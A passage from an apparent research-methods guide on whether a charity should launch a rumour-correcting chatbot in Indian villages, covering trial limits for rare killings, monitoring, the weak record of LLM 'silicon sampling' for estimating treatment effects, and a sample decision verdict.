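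Trials can't settle the question for killings, which are too rare for any feasible trial to measure. If nobody is killed in a year-long trial of 10,000 people, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 a year, by a standard rule of thumb that sets the upper limit at 3 ÷ n when nothing happens to n people. That limit is almost 4,000 times the rate implied by the BBC's count, so a trial without killings is no evidence that the chatbot is safe.

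The charity also needs to monitor what happens after the launch. Some months beforehand, it could start counting attacks, threats against strangers and calls to the police in all six districts. It could then launch in the districts in random order, comparing those that have the chatbot with those still waiting. Non-fatal events are more common than deaths, so counting them would show a sudden change sooner. The same staff should count in the same way everywhere, because closer attention alone produces more reports. The charity should also agree in advance what would make it suspend the chatbot, and give villagers a number to call if a crowd is gathering. This monitoring could reveal a large or sudden danger, but it couldn't show that the chatbot prevents killings.

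### Can simulated villagers replace a trial?

In silicon sampling, a language model answers a questionnaire as though it were a particular person. A researcher might describe a 34-year-old farmer in Bihar who left school at eleven, ask the model how he would react to the chatbot's reply, and repeat this for thousands of invented villagers. This is very cheap and doesn't require sending interviewers into villages.

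There is some good evidence that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. The economist Steve Bickley describes a study in *Nature*, led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments on Americans surprisingly well. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated people responded in the same direction as real ones in three foreign-policy experiments, though the size of the simulated response could be wrong. The original experiments date from 2022, so the model's training data may have included the results.

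Simulated survey answers have a worse record across countries. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) had two small language models answer 42 questions as respondents from 30 European countries. Adding the country's name to a profile of age, birth year and gender raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Adding more details about the person brought no consistent improvement. The models' answers apparently reflected a general impression of each country, and they hardly captured differences between its residents. A simple average of neighbouring countries came closer than the models to the true level on 41 of the 42 questions.

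A simulation can predict people's answers well and still get the effect of a treatment wrong. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used LLMs to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways of changing climate attitudes and behaviour. The LLMs matched individual answers about as well as simple regressions did, but their estimates of the treatments' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the regressions. The regressions had an advantage because they were fitted to real participants' answers. When Li and Ji chose the instructions that made the simulated answers most realistic, the errors in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine comparisons.

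The models did worst on behaviour, which the charity cares about most. The correlation between belief in climate change and willingness to act on it was only 0.11 among real people, but 0.39 among GPT-4o-mini's simulated people. A simulated villager who stops believing the kidnapping story would probably also stop forwarding it, even if a real one would keep forwarding it.

The charity might hope to fix this by training a model on its own pilot. Batistoni and colleagues tried that with the Ghanaian trial and a Swedish one. Models given related studies but no pilot data estimated the effect of a Swedish payment at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points, when the real effect was 4.7. After training on the pilot, the models produced realistic vaccination rates, but they had largely copied the pilot, including its errors. In Sweden the payment's raw effect in the pilot was 1.6 points, and the models trained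 on the pilot alone estimated 1.6 to 2.8. In Ghana they mostly memorised which pilot villages had high vaccination rates, which helped little in other villages. Their forecasts of the treatments' effects were no more accurate than a forecast of no effect, allowing for the noise in the trials.

None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. But Batistoni and colleagues trace the failure to the data, since a table of people's ages and schooling doesn't show how a treatment they have never had would affect them. A better model would need to have learned from other sources how people like these villagers respond to a chatbot, and very few experiments provide that evidence.

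Simulated answers can still supplement real ones. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study methods that take predictions for many people and correct them by the errors measured on a smaller group of real participants. The correction protects the estimate even if the model is poor, so a bad model costs money but doesn't mislead. The gain depends on how well the predictions track real answers. In the Swedish trial, Batistoni and colleagues found that it was almost exactly

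1 ÷ (1 − 0.75 × r²)

where r is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, after allowing for what the trial's analysis already adjusts for, and 0.75 is the share of the evaluation sample whose outcomes the method treats as unknown. A correlation of 0.4 gives 1.14, as if the researchers had recruited 14% more people. For the charity's pilot, that would be about 150 extra villagers. A regression on four questions about vaccines did about as well as the best model.

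The charity should therefore leave simulated villagers out of its combined estimate. It could use them to find confusing questions or to narrow ten wordings of a reply to three for the pilot, which is close to the screening role that Li and Ji recommend. It could also test the simulation on a known local result. Facebook's tips reduced belief in false headlines among Indians online but had no detectable effect in villages in Uttar Pradesh. If simulated villagers respond to the tips as the online sample did, they are not a guide to how real villagers respond. A match with the village result would be less conclusive, because the model's training data may include the study.

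### Common failures and a model verdict

Most of the errors in carrying a finding abroad leave a trace that a careful reader can spot.

| Failure | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Mistaking different answers for different effects | The results for each country combine the treatment and control groups |
| Claiming that an effect differs because it was significant in only one country | No interval for the gap between the countries |
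| Claiming that an effect is the same because it was significant in both | The same missing interval, often with a few hundred people in one country |
| Using the confidence interval for an average as a forecast for a new country | No figure for how much the effect varies between countries |
| Treating an online panel as a nation | The sample is far younger or better educated than the census |
| Confusing the effect of using a tool with the effect of offering it | No figure for how many people took up the offer |
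| Explaining a difference by "culture" | No measured characteristic that could have turned out otherwise |
| Moving from beliefs to violence | The recommendation mentions an outcome that the study never measured |
| Trusting a simulation because it sounds right | The validation compares answers, but not effects |

A good verdict names the people, the outcome, the range, the decision and what would change it. The charity's might read:

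A full conversation with the chatbot lowered American panel members' belief in a kidnapping rumour when measured minutes later. Trials in ten countries and a pilot with 1,070 villagers together suggest a fall of about 2 points in these villages, with a plausible range from a 2.8-point rise to a 6.8-point fall. There is about a one-in-three chance that belief falls by at least the 3 points needed to cover costs. The charity will not launch now. It will run a second trial with about 4,300 villagers, in one district with few experienced internet users and one with many, and will launch if belief falls by 3.4 points or more. None of this evidence shows whether the chatbot would prevent or provoke violence, so the charity will record attacks and threats in all six districts from today and will suspend any later launch if they rise where the chatbot is available but not elsewhere.
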